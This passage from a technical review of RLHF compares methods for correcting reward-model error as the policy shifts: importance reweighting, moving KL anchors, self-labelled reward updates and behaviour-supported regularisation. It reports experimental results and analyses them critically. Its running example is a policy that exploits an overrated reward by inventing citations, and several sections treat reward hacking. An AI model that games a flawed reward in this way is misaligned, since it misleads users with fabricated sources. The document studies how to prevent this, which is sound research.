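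Reweighting can correct the slope of the straight-line reward model for answer length in the earlier example. Without weights, the slope is 1. The $\beta = 0.5$ policy already has the best mean length, 2. Refitting the line with exact weights for that policy would give a slope of 0, so further training would no longer lengthen the answers.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on how far the weighted fit can fall short. Let $L_\theta$ be the Bradley-Terry loss on the current policy's pairs, $\tilde r$ the reward model fitted to $n$ weighted pairs, and $r^\circ$ the best reward model in the model class for the current policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

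$$L_\theta(\tilde r) - L_\theta(r^\circ) \le 4\,W_{\max}\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W_{\max}\,C_\ell\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $W_{\max}$ and $C_\ell$ are the largest weight and the largest loss any pair can have. $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model class can fit pure noise in $n$ examples. Both terms shrink to zero as $n$ grows, so the weighted fit is consistent, meaning that with unlimited ratings it reaches the lowest loss available in its class. An unweighted fit doesn't have this guarantee when the model class doesn't include the rater's true rule. Ackermann and colleagues add that a consistent reward model still doesn't guarantee that policy training will reach the best policy.

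Both terms are also proportional to $W_{\max}$, which can be very large.

### The cost in variance

In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.5$, the density ratio is about 0.47 for plain answers, 3.5 for detailed answers and 26 for answers with invented citations. A pair of plain answers gets a weight of 0.22, a pair with one detailed answer and one with invented citations gets 91, and a pair in which both answers have invented citations gets 669.

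With $W_{\max} = 669$, the bound is useless for 1,000 pairs. If scores span a range of at most 3, no pair's loss can exceed 3.05, but at 95% confidence the bound's second term alone is 175. Matching the guarantee of an unweighted fit on its own distribution would take $669^2$ (about 450,000) times as many ratings.

The bound is a worst case. A more typical measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. For weights that average 1, it is approximately

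$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]}$$

For single responses to one prompt, the mean squared weight is the square of the coverage coefficient, $C^2$. The weight for a pair is the product of two independent ratios, so its mean square is $C^4$. With $C = 2.83$, that is about 64, so 1,000 rated pairs have an effective sample size of about 16.

Much of this loss comes from pairs with invented citations on both sides, which occur only once in 10,000 pairs and carry no information about score differences. But leaving out every pair whose two answers are of the same kind helps only a little. About 182 of the 1,000 pairs compare different kinds of answer, and after weighting they are worth about 24. Roughly two of them compare a detailed answer with one that has invented citations, and those two carry a quarter of the total weight of the 182. If the rater made an unusual choice on one of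 those two pairs, the refitted reward model would mostly reproduce it.

In the three-answer example, weighting only adds noise, because a reward model with a separate score for each kind of answer can already express the true rule.

In the length example, where weighting does correct something, the loss of effective sample size is similar at first. For the $\beta = 0.5$ policy, 1,000 old scored answers are worth about 18 from the current policy. For the $\beta = 0.25$ policy, whose mean length is 4, the mean squared weight is $e^{16}$, so it would take about 9 million old answers to match one from the current policy. Reweighting therefore needs the most data when the policy has moved furthest, which is also when the unweighted reward model is most wrong.

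Longer text makes the problem worse. A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the response's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose the token ratios are independent and each has a mean square of 1.02. For a pair of 106-token answers, the mean squared weight is $1.02^{212}$, or about 67, so 1,000 weighted pairs carry about as much information as 15 unweighted ones. For a pair of 500-token answers, the mean squared weight is about 400 million. Real token ratios aren't independent, but the example shows how small changes in token probabilities can multiply into weights that leave almost no usable data.

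### Flattened and relative weights

Shimodaira's paper on covariate shift also proposed raising each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\eta$ to 1 keeps the exact weights, while 0 leaves the data unweighted. Intermediate values reduce the variance but fit the reward model to a distribution between those of the two policies.

The length example can be solved exactly for any exponent $\eta$. When the current policy has $\beta = 0.5$, the answers have a mean length of $2\eta$ under the flattened weights, and the line fitted to them has a slope of $1 - \eta$.

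| Exponent $\eta$ | Slope of the fitted line | What 1,000 scored answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact weights) | 0 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 368 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 961 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 0 (no weights) | 1 | 1,000 |

An exponent of 0.5 recovers much of the data and removes half of the error in the slope, while an exponent of 0.001 keeps all of the data but removes almost none of the error.

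If the policy is at the optimum of KL-penalised training, raising the density ratio to the power $\eta$ fits the reward model, on any one prompt, to the policy that a penalty of $\beta/\eta$ would have produced. An exponent of 0.001 corresponds to a penalty a thousand times as strong, which would have left the policy almost unchanged.

Relative weights are an alternative that Yamada and colleagues proposed in 2011. They compare the new distribution with a mixture of the old and the new:

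$$W_\alpha = \frac{P_\theta}{\alpha P_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha) P_\theta} = \frac{W}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)W}$$

No relative weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the cap is 10, and the 1,000 pairs in the three-answer example have an effective sample size of about 260 instead of 16. The pair weight of 669 falls to 9.9, while the weight of 0.22 for two plain answers barely changes. The lower variance again comes with some bias, because the rare pairs that matter most for the current policy count for less than they should.

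### Training in rounds

An exact correction would require a new reward model after every policy update, which would take too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead train in rounds. The first round is ordinary RLHF because the current and reference policies start out identical, so every weight is 1. After 100,000 sampled responses, they compute weights for the old pairs under the new policy, train another reward model on the weighted pairs and continue policy training against it. A run of three rounds therefore uses two reweighted reward models.

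They also make two changes at the start of each new round. First, they move the anchor of the KL penalty from the reference policy to the current policy, because the new reward model is supposed to be accurate there. Second, they reset the value function and the optimiser's stored state, since both were tuned to the previous reward model. The value function is a network that predicts the score the policy can expect on a prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in most of their runs, uses this prediction as a baseline for whether a response did better than usual.

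The first experiment replaces text with a point in a square. The true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model, a network with four hidden units, is too small to reproduce the bumps. With ordinary PPO, true reward rose, then fell as the policy moved to where the reward model was wrong. With exact, unflattened weights and a new reward model every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

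This experiment meets the theoretical conditions under which weighting should work. The model class clearly omits the true rule, and the initial policy is a broad bell curve whose density varies by a factor of only about 25 across the square, so every region has rated examples nearby.

### Results with language models

For summarisation, Ackermann and colleagues used the Reddit posts from Stiennon and colleagues' study. They sampled 278,496 pairs of responses from the supervised model and labelled them with a simulated rater, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series. For chat, they used the AlpacaFarm dataset of short requests, restricted to answers of at most 106 tokens. The win rates in the table show how often the simulated rater scored a policy's answer above the dataset's reference answer. Pythia and Qwen 2.5 are families of open language models.

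| Task and model | Supervised model | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

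The 6.9B runs used a related algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value function. Reweighting beat ordinary training in every comparison, although by only three or four points on chat. In summarisation, two rounds of reweighting with 200,000 training samples beat PPO with 300,000, so extra policy training doesn't explain the improvement.

Only the first row averages over several runs. Across its three seeds, the standard deviation was 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two rounds and 1.7 for three rounds, so its gain is fairly secure. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is much less secure. Its PPO baseline scored well below that of the smaller Pythia 1B, and Ackermann and colleagues had not tuned its KL penalty.

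A repeat of the 1B summarisation experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both the rater and the final judge. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, rising to 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one particular simulated rater. Because the same model filled both roles, the check could not reveal that model's own errors.

Three rounds took modestly longer than ordinary PPO, at 653 minutes versus 549 on eight GPUs. It took about 10 minutes to compute the weights for each new reward model and 42 minutes to train it. In a separate single-seed run, the win rate rose further to 74.4% after four rounds but only to 74.9% after five.

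### What produced the gains

All runs in the table used flattened, relative weights with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. These settings make the weights nearly equal. A pair with a log ratio of 100 nats is $e^{100}$ times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy, but flattening alone would give it a weight of about 1.1. The cap on relative weights lowers this further, since it limits every weight to at most $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90.

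For answers of 106 tokens, taking the geometric mean of the token ratios means using an exponent of $1/106$, or about 0.009. Ackermann and colleagues used 0.001, which they say is roughly equivalent, but it makes the weights much flatter. The consistency proof does not apply to such weights. With unlimited ratings, the reward model would approach the best fit for a distribution very close to the reference policy's, which is the fit the method was meant to replace.

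They did test larger exponents in single runs of two rounds with Pythia 1B, without the cap:

| Exponent $\eta$ | Weight at a log ratio of +100 | Weight at a log ratio of −100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 0.74 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.37 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 0.05 | 72.2% |

PPO scored 64.4% in this comparison. The win rate doesn't change in any regular way as the weights go from almost equal to very unequal, as it should if the weights were responsible for the improvement, and the differences are about the size of the variation between seeds. A simpler explanation is that most of the gain came from something other than the weights, though larger weights could have corrected more bias while adding enough noise to cancel the benefit.

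The ablation, in which Ackermann and colleagues tested parts of the method separately, points to the moved KL anchor. It also used a single seed of Pythia 1B:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL anchor moved, first reward model kept | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

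Moving the anchor without changing the reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the three-round method. Everything else, including the reweighted reward models, accounts for the other 4.2 points, or only 1.1 points when compared with the two-round method.

Even those points may not come from the weights. None of the reported runs retrains the reward model with equal weights, although the weights they use, between about 0.9 and 1.002, are nearly equal. A model retrained with equal weights would still differ a little from the first one because training involves chance, and a policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors might lose some of its advantage under the second. Without an equal-weight run for comparison, the effect of weighting cannot be separated from the effect of replacing the reward model.

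Retraining the reward model every 10,000 samples gave much worse results than retraining it every 100,000. This is also hard to reconcile with the covariate-shift explanation, since more frequent retraining keeps the reward model closer to the current policy and so should help. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value function needs time to recover after each reset, which would hide any benefit from fresher weights.

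### Moving the anchor without reweighting

In theory, moving the anchor should make overoptimisation worse. If the reward model stays the same, two rounds of training at $\beta = 1$ have the same optimal policy as one round at $\beta = 0.5$. In the three-answer example, the second round lowers true quality from 0.140 to 0.056. Moving the anchor might still help if the original penalty was too strong, but Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the penalty improved PPO without making it as good as the full method.

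A follow-up by the same lead author, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), kept one reward model throughout and moved the anchor at regular intervals. On the same summarisation task, but with GRPO training, this raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B. Again, no fixed penalty strength did as well for Pythia 1B.

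Their explanation is that policies exploiting a reward model's errors tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy would greatly lower the score, and that long training within each round moves the policy toward flatter regions. To check this, they sampled responses from the current Pythia 1B policy, had the simulated rater label them and measured the fixed reward model's Bradley-Terry loss. As training went on within a round, the policy gradients became smaller and the loss fell, meaning the same reward model had become more accurate on the policy's current responses.

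If this account is right, two policies equally far from the rated data can encounter very different amounts of reward error, so distance is only part of the problem. The supporting proof assumes that the policy chooses points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, and that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring points. It is unclear whether either condition holds for text. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues also warn that their method might make matters worse if the reward model is wrong over a broad, flat region.

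Moving the anchor did not always help. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on summaries, GRPO scored 82.5% with a fixed anchor and 82.0% with a moving one. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 nano as the rater, a moving anchor was slightly better than a fixed one for the 0.5B Qwen model and worse for the 1.5B and 3B models. Penalising large policy gradients directly, with no KL penalty, gave the best result at all three sizes.

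The Qwen 1.5B result is the best evidence that retraining the reward model adds to the benefit of the moving anchor. In the 2025 experiments, the full method raised Qwen 1.5B's win rate on summaries from 80.5% to 89.6%. The moving anchor alone did not produce this gain in the 2026 experiments. But the two papers used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the 2025 figure comes from one seed.

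### Weighting by probability instead of by ratio

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, had already used weights to make old ratings resemble new ones. Their method, Weighted Preference Optimization, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on rated pairs without a separate reward model. DPO puts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the Bradley-Terry loss where the reward model's score would normally go. Zhou and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the current policy's probability of writing both responses:

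$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

They justify this with a thought experiment in which they sample pairs from the current policy and discard any that the old data cannot label. The remaining pairs would appear in proportion to the product above. This argument treats the old data as a list in which each pair appears once, but Ackermann and colleagues point out that the data are a sample from a policy that was more likely to produce some responses than others. A correct weight must therefore divide by that policy's probabilities. The product alone is right only if the old policy gave every response the same probability.

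The difference can reverse the direction of the correction. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.5$, plain answers make up 90% of the reference policy's answers and invented citations make up 1%. Correct weighting changes these shares to 42.6% and 25.9%, but weighting by the current policy's probabilities changes them to 92.5% and 0.6%. Plain answers were already common in the data, and this weighting counts their frequency a second time.

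Probability weights have a practical advantage over density ratios when nobody knows which policy wrote the old responses. Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose roughly 63,000 pairs came from a variety of other models, so density ratios would be hard to compute.

Zhou and colleagues also replace the product of a response's token probabilities with their geometric mean, because the product shrinks as responses get longer. The geometric mean still gives low weights to responses where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens. If the policy splits its probability equally among ten tokens at some point in a response, each has a probability of 0.1, even though all ten are typical of the policy. They therefore divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. Here that average is also 0.1, so the token gets a weight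 of 1.

On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an automated judge compares answers with GPT-4-turbo's, the weights raised the length-adjusted win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a 7B Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for an 8B Llama 3 model. These are averages over five seeds, and both gains were statistically significant. Without the adjustment for uncertain tokens, the Mistral model reached 22.0%.

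Another test casts doubt on the covariate-shift explanation. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response's probability worked about as well as using both responses' probabilities. Weighting only by the preferred response's probability usually worked worse than using no weights. The covariate-shift argument applies equally to both responses, so it doesn't explain this difference. Part of the benefit may come from the way DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, which may help more when the policy still generates those responses.

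Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting old pairs did not close the gap with training on the policy's own outputs. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, weighting beat plain DPO in only three of the six combinations of task and model. The win rate rose from 43.7% to 47.0% for Pythia 1B on summaries, but fell for both models on chat.

### Weights in networks that can fit all their data

A more general problem with importance weighting is that its effect on large neural networks can fade during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image and text classifiers with class weights in ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes over the data, most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

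Weights matter when a model has to sacrifice accuracy on some examples to do better on others. The straight line in the length example has to do this because it cannot fit both short and long answers. A network large enough to classify every training example correctly can avoid this tradeoff by bringing every example's loss close to zero, and a loss near zero stays near zero when multiplied by 256.

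*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives this a theoretical basis by analysing which of the many perfect solutions gradient descent tends to find. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect how well a network generalises after a finite number of training steps, partly through the margin by which it separates the classes. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also restores some of their effect. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfying because the influence of the weights then depends on a setting unrelated to the shift being corrected. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, had no comparable effect.

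Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weighting disappear, but how far this result applies to reward models depends on how long developers train them. A reward model that sees each rating only once or twice may stop training before it fits them all, so the weights could still influence it. But in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, simulated raters always preferred the higher-scoring response, which produces labels with no contradictions that a large enough network could fit perfectly. The weights in those experiments were also far closer to equal than Byrd and Lipton's.

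Reweighting therefore helps much only when the reward model is too limited to fit the old ratings and the current policy is still close enough to the reference policy for those ratings to be informative. Language models tend to fail both conditions, since the networks are flexible and the texts are long. Some newer work instead gives the reward model different information. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds it the current policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes while processing text.

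## Refreshing the reward model without new ratings

Reweighting changes how much each old example counts but adds no new ones. Developers can also sample new responses from the current policy, which requires only computation, and use them to update the reward model. They then need a substitute for a rater's judgment of those responses.

Suppose two raters agree on every pair in the rating data but disagree about invented citations, which never appear there. A method that uses only the old ratings and unrated samples will produce the same reward model for both, apart from chance variation, and that model will be wrong for at least one of them. Unrated samples show what the policy now writes, but using them to learn about a rater's preferences requires an assumption linking the two. Methods that update the reward model differ mainly in that assumption.

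### Majority agreement in place of a rater

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, assume that the answer a policy gives most often is probably a good one. After an ordinary round of RLHF, they sample ten responses to each unrated instruction, and a separate language model groups responses that imply each other. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response in an artificial pair, and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. They retrain the reward model on both human and artificial preferences, then train a new policy against it, starting again from the supervised model.

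They tested this with a 7B LLaMA model on AlpacaFarm's 805 test instructions, measuring how often its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. When simulated raters supplied the ratings and judged the results, the win rate rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2%. When people did both, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gain with human raters is weak evidence on its own.

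Lang and colleagues also checked the artificial preferences against the simulated rater's judgments and compared their rule with simpler ones:

| Source of the artificial preference | Agreement with the simulated rater | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy judges a random pair | 52% | 46.0% |
| First reward model ranks a random pair | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, all instructions | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, if it has at least half the responses | 59% | 50.2% |

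Guessing would score 50%, so even the best rule produces very noisy labels. Ranking random pairs with the first reward model accounts for 2.1 of the 3.4 points gained over PPO. Length may account for some of the rest, because the preferred responses in the artificial pairs averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, and the win rate isn't adjusted for length.

The method did worse than plain PPO when Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented it for their reweighting study. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it won 57.1% of comparisons, while plain PPO won 62.9%. One possible reason is that they already had about 278,000 pairs with error-free simulated labels, whereas Lang and colleagues started from ratings on 10,000 instructions. Adding labels that are right 59% of the time is more likely to worsen a large, clean dataset than to improve it.

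Majority agreement is most plausible as a sign of quality when a question has one right answer and the wrong answers vary. It is of little use for open-ended requests. For "Describe the life and reign of King Charles II", the largest group contained 10% of the responses, so the method rejected the instruction. It accepted a request for synonyms of "tenacious", where 70% of the responses agreed. The reward model therefore gets no new training signal on many of the prompts where quality is a matter of judgment.

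Agreement can also be misleading when the policy already exploits an error in the reward model. In the three-answer example, the policy at $\beta = 0.25$ invents citations 84% of the time. If each group contained one of the three kinds of answer, nearly every artificial preference would favour invented citations, and retraining would strengthen the error.

Lang and colleagues' other variant adds a loss instead of creating preferences. It treats two responses to the same instruction as two views of the same thing, so the loss keeps what their internal representations share and discards what differs. This raised the simulated win rate to 49.1%. The assumption is odd for a reward model, which has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. The method works only if the discarded differences are superficial, and only the human preferences in the training data stop the model from discarding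 differences in quality too.

### Carrying old preferences over to new responses

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaRM, a method that trains the reward model to distinguish between new responses while preserving the preferences in the old pairs.

Let $J(\theta)$ measure how well the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, separates the new responses by score, and let $L(\theta)$ be its loss on the old rated pairs. Each update first takes a trial step of size $\eta$ that increases $J$, then computes the gradient of $L$ at the trial point and uses it to change the original parameters. For a small step,

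$$L(\theta + \eta \nabla J) \approx L(\theta) + \eta\, \nabla J \cdot \nabla L$$

Minimising the last term favours parameters for which separating the new responses further would also reduce the loss on the old rated pairs. The rated pairs therefore constrain how the reward model separates new responses.

An earlier version of the paper, *MetaRM* (2024), gives results for two rounds on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset. Human judges preferred the first-round policy in 48% of comparisons with the supervised model, preferred the supervised model in 20%, and rated the rest as ties. After the second round, the figures were 63% and 9%. Since ordinary RLHF also tends to beat the supervised model, these comparisons don't separate the effect of meta-learning from that of more training.

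MetaRM assumes that whatever distinguishes good responses from bad ones in the old pairs also does so among the new responses. A wide spread of scores is no evidence of this. In the three-answer example, scoring answers with invented citations at 5 separates them from plain answers just as well as scoring them at −5. Only the old ratings can show whether the score should be positive or negative, and very few of them compare answers with invented citations to plain ones.

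Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, make a similar assumption about the reward model's internal representations. Their method, DIAL, gives a language model two outputs. One is a reward score, trained on rated pairs from an old domain. The other, called the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the representations of old and new text, meaning the least average distance needed to move one distribution onto the other. Training adjusts the language model to shrink that distance, so that its representations of old and new text become hard to tell apart while those of preferred and rejected responses stay separate.

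Their supporting bound limits the reward model's error on new text, where error is the average probability it gives to the wrong response in a pair:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $K$ is the maximum rate at which the score can change with the text. Unlike the coverage coefficient, $W_1$ stays finite when old and new text don't overlap.

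DIAL worked best on translated answers, where the old preferences should carry over because translation changes the words but not which answer is better. Wu and Choudhury trained on English answers from Reddit and tested on translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Average accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, the same as for a reward model trained on labelled translations.

The test closest to RLHF, where outputs often grow longer, shifted from short fragments of argument to long student essays. DIAL raised the correlation with the essays' true ratings from 0.516 to 0.577, but a model trained on rated essays reached 0.857, so DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap. On a rank-based correlation, it did slightly worse than two simpler methods. None of the tests involved a policy that changed during training.

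The length example shows how matching representations can go wrong. At $\beta = 0.25$, the mean length has moved from 0 to 4. A network could make old and new lengths nearly indistinguishable by subtracting 4 from every length above 2. A score that rises with this adjusted length would rank about 96% of old pairs correctly and about 96% of new pairs backwards, because extra length improves most old answers and harms most new ones. The bound doesn't account for this failure because it has no term for a change in which features make a response better.

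### Training on the reward model's own rankings

Two methods from 2026 update the reward model throughout reinforcement learning and use its own scores as labels. R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group sampled for a prompt and treats them as a preferred and a rejected response. It also adds a loss term that widens the differences between scores within the group. A small added module combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's representation of the response, and R2M updates only this module and the final scoring layer.

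The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO. The chat figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Updated on its own rankings, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, module untrained | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

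Updating the reward model on its own rankings improved chat results slightly but lowered summary results by more than eight points, so any lasting benefit must depend on the policy's hidden states. In the R2M experiments, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in deeper layers. The policy's representations may therefore give the reward model useful features that it lacks. With the Llama policy, the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

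However, the reward model still learns from its own rankings how to turn these features into judgments. On chat, training with only the term that widens score differences, without preferred or rejected labels, reached 31.5%, about half of the full gain. The team's theoretical bound also offers limited support, because the hidden states reduce its term for the reward model's basic error but not its term for the policy's shift.

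Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses creates false preferences when the responses are equally good. Their method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output, the value anchor, which predicts the current policy's average score on a prompt. Responses that score above the anchor count as good and those below it as bad, and training pushes the scores of both sets further from the anchor. If every response to a prompt falls on the same side, the prompt contributes nothing to this part of the training.

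They illustrate the difference with a prompt asking for the topic of a passage about early colour film. The highest-scoring response was "Color motion-picture photography" at 7.72, and the lowest was "Color cinematography" at 7.47. Pairing them would teach the reward model to prefer one correct answer to another. Both scored above SAVE's anchor of 5.38, so SAVE counted both as good.

But if those were the highest and lowest scores, the group's true average lay between them. An accurate anchor would have put the two answers on opposite sides, so SAVE avoided the false preference only because its anchor was more than 2 points too low. SAVE also ignores responses too close to the anchor, which would help here. With the published settings, however, the required distance falls from 1.1 at the start of training to zero halfway through. When Wang and colleagues replaced the learned anchor with the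 group average, accuracy fell from 76.0% to about 69%.

SAVE raised average accuracy across six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% when a 4B Qwen3 model supplied the responses, and to 76.7% with a weaker 3B Qwen 2.5 model. More training on existing preference data, without SAVE, raised it to 76.4%. With the Qwen3 policy frozen, SAVE reached only 76.5%, so most of its gain depended on the policy changing. These benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, so they measure general accuracy rather than accuracy on the current policy's outputs.

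The effect on policies was also modest. For the Qwen3 policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% with GRPO, 52.0% with R2M, 53.3% with SAVE, and 54.2% for a new policy trained against the improved reward model. For the Qwen 2.5 policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate by 1.1 points, compared with 3.1 in the R2M paper, and lowered the unadjusted rate from 24.4% to 21.1%. The two papers used different reward models and judges, so the smaller gain doesn't contradict the original result, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the setup.

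Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy training produces responses that are hard for the current reward model, and conclude that these responses are informative. One condition is that training increases the reward model's squared error on the policy's outputs, as happens in overoptimisation. Such responses can expose the reward model's errors without correcting them. In the three-answer example, the reward model scores invented citations highest and plain answers lowest, so R2M's rule would pair the two and label the invented citation as preferred. SAVE with an accurate anchor would count invented citations as good once its distance requirement had relaxed. Both methods would tend to raise the score for invented citations, which is already too high.

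Retraining a reward model on its own rankings of new responses works only if those rankings are mostly right. It may help the model apply what it has already learned more consistently, but it fails on the responses the model overrates, which policy training favours.

### Keeping the policy close to rated text

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. BSPO leaves the reward model fixed and discourages the policy from writing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. It doesn't need a substitute for new ratings because it tries to avoid the responses that would require them.

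The reward model keeps its next-token output layer, which learns from the rated responses which tokens tend to follow which text. If this layer gives a token written by the policy a probability below 0.0001, BSPO treats the token as unsupported. It sets the value function's training target for that token to −15, a very low value, so PPO trains the policy to avoid it. Supported tokens receive no such penalty, whereas the KL penalty discourages all movement away from the reference policy, including movement towards other text that raters have judged.

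Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method improves steadily until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. They define "best" by the reward model's score, so the guarantee covers true quality only if the reward model is accurate on supported responses.

To check this, they paired responses from policies in training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and used an 8B Llama 3 reward model as the simulated rater. The smaller reward model agreed with the simulated rater on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported responses. Unsupported responses also became more common during training, so other changes in the policy may explain part of the difference.

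They then trained a 7B policy, Alpaca, against reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, the simulated rater's score kept rising at all three sizes and finished higher than with any of the five other methods, most of which led to overoptimisation. These included plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, and penalties based on disagreement among four reward models. BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than the KL penalty did, so it did more than keep the policy close to its starting point.

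In the three-answer example, if a single token marks the start of an invented citation and appears there once in a million answers, it falls below the support threshold and BSPO penalises it. A token that appears there in 1% of answers counts as supported, and the policy can exploit the error as before. The rule also does little to constrain whole responses, because it applies to individual tokens. It limits each token's density ratio to about 10,000, but over 100 tokens the product can reach $10^{400}$, so a policy could combine familiar words into a kind of answer that no rater has seen.

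BSPO also prevents the policy from finding better answers that depend on unsupported tokens. Dai and colleagues point out that unfamiliar prompts are also difficult, because the rated data may not support any response to them.

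## Experiments in which a simulated rater judges fresh outputs

Developers who can afford new ratings can have the rater judge fresh responses from the current policy, which is called on-policy relabelling. They then retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. Repeating this cycle is called iterated data collection. Researchers can study many rounds cheaply by simulating the rater.

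### One round and many rounds

In 2022, Gao and colleagues worked out how much the extra rounds should help, starting from measurements of a single round. They trained a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against reward models of different sizes, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked its score under their simulated rater. They measured the policy's movement by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. With the initial policy's score set to zero, the simulated rater's score followed the curve

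$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. It falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ but nearly the same $\alpha$, so the policy could move further before the simulated rater's score began to fall. The size of the policy made little difference, and the score for a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as for the smaller one. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the simulated rater's score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their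 training settings.

Training on more comparisons also helped, but repeating the same ones made little difference. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the reward models had an average loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, barely better than the 0.693 that guessing would give. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

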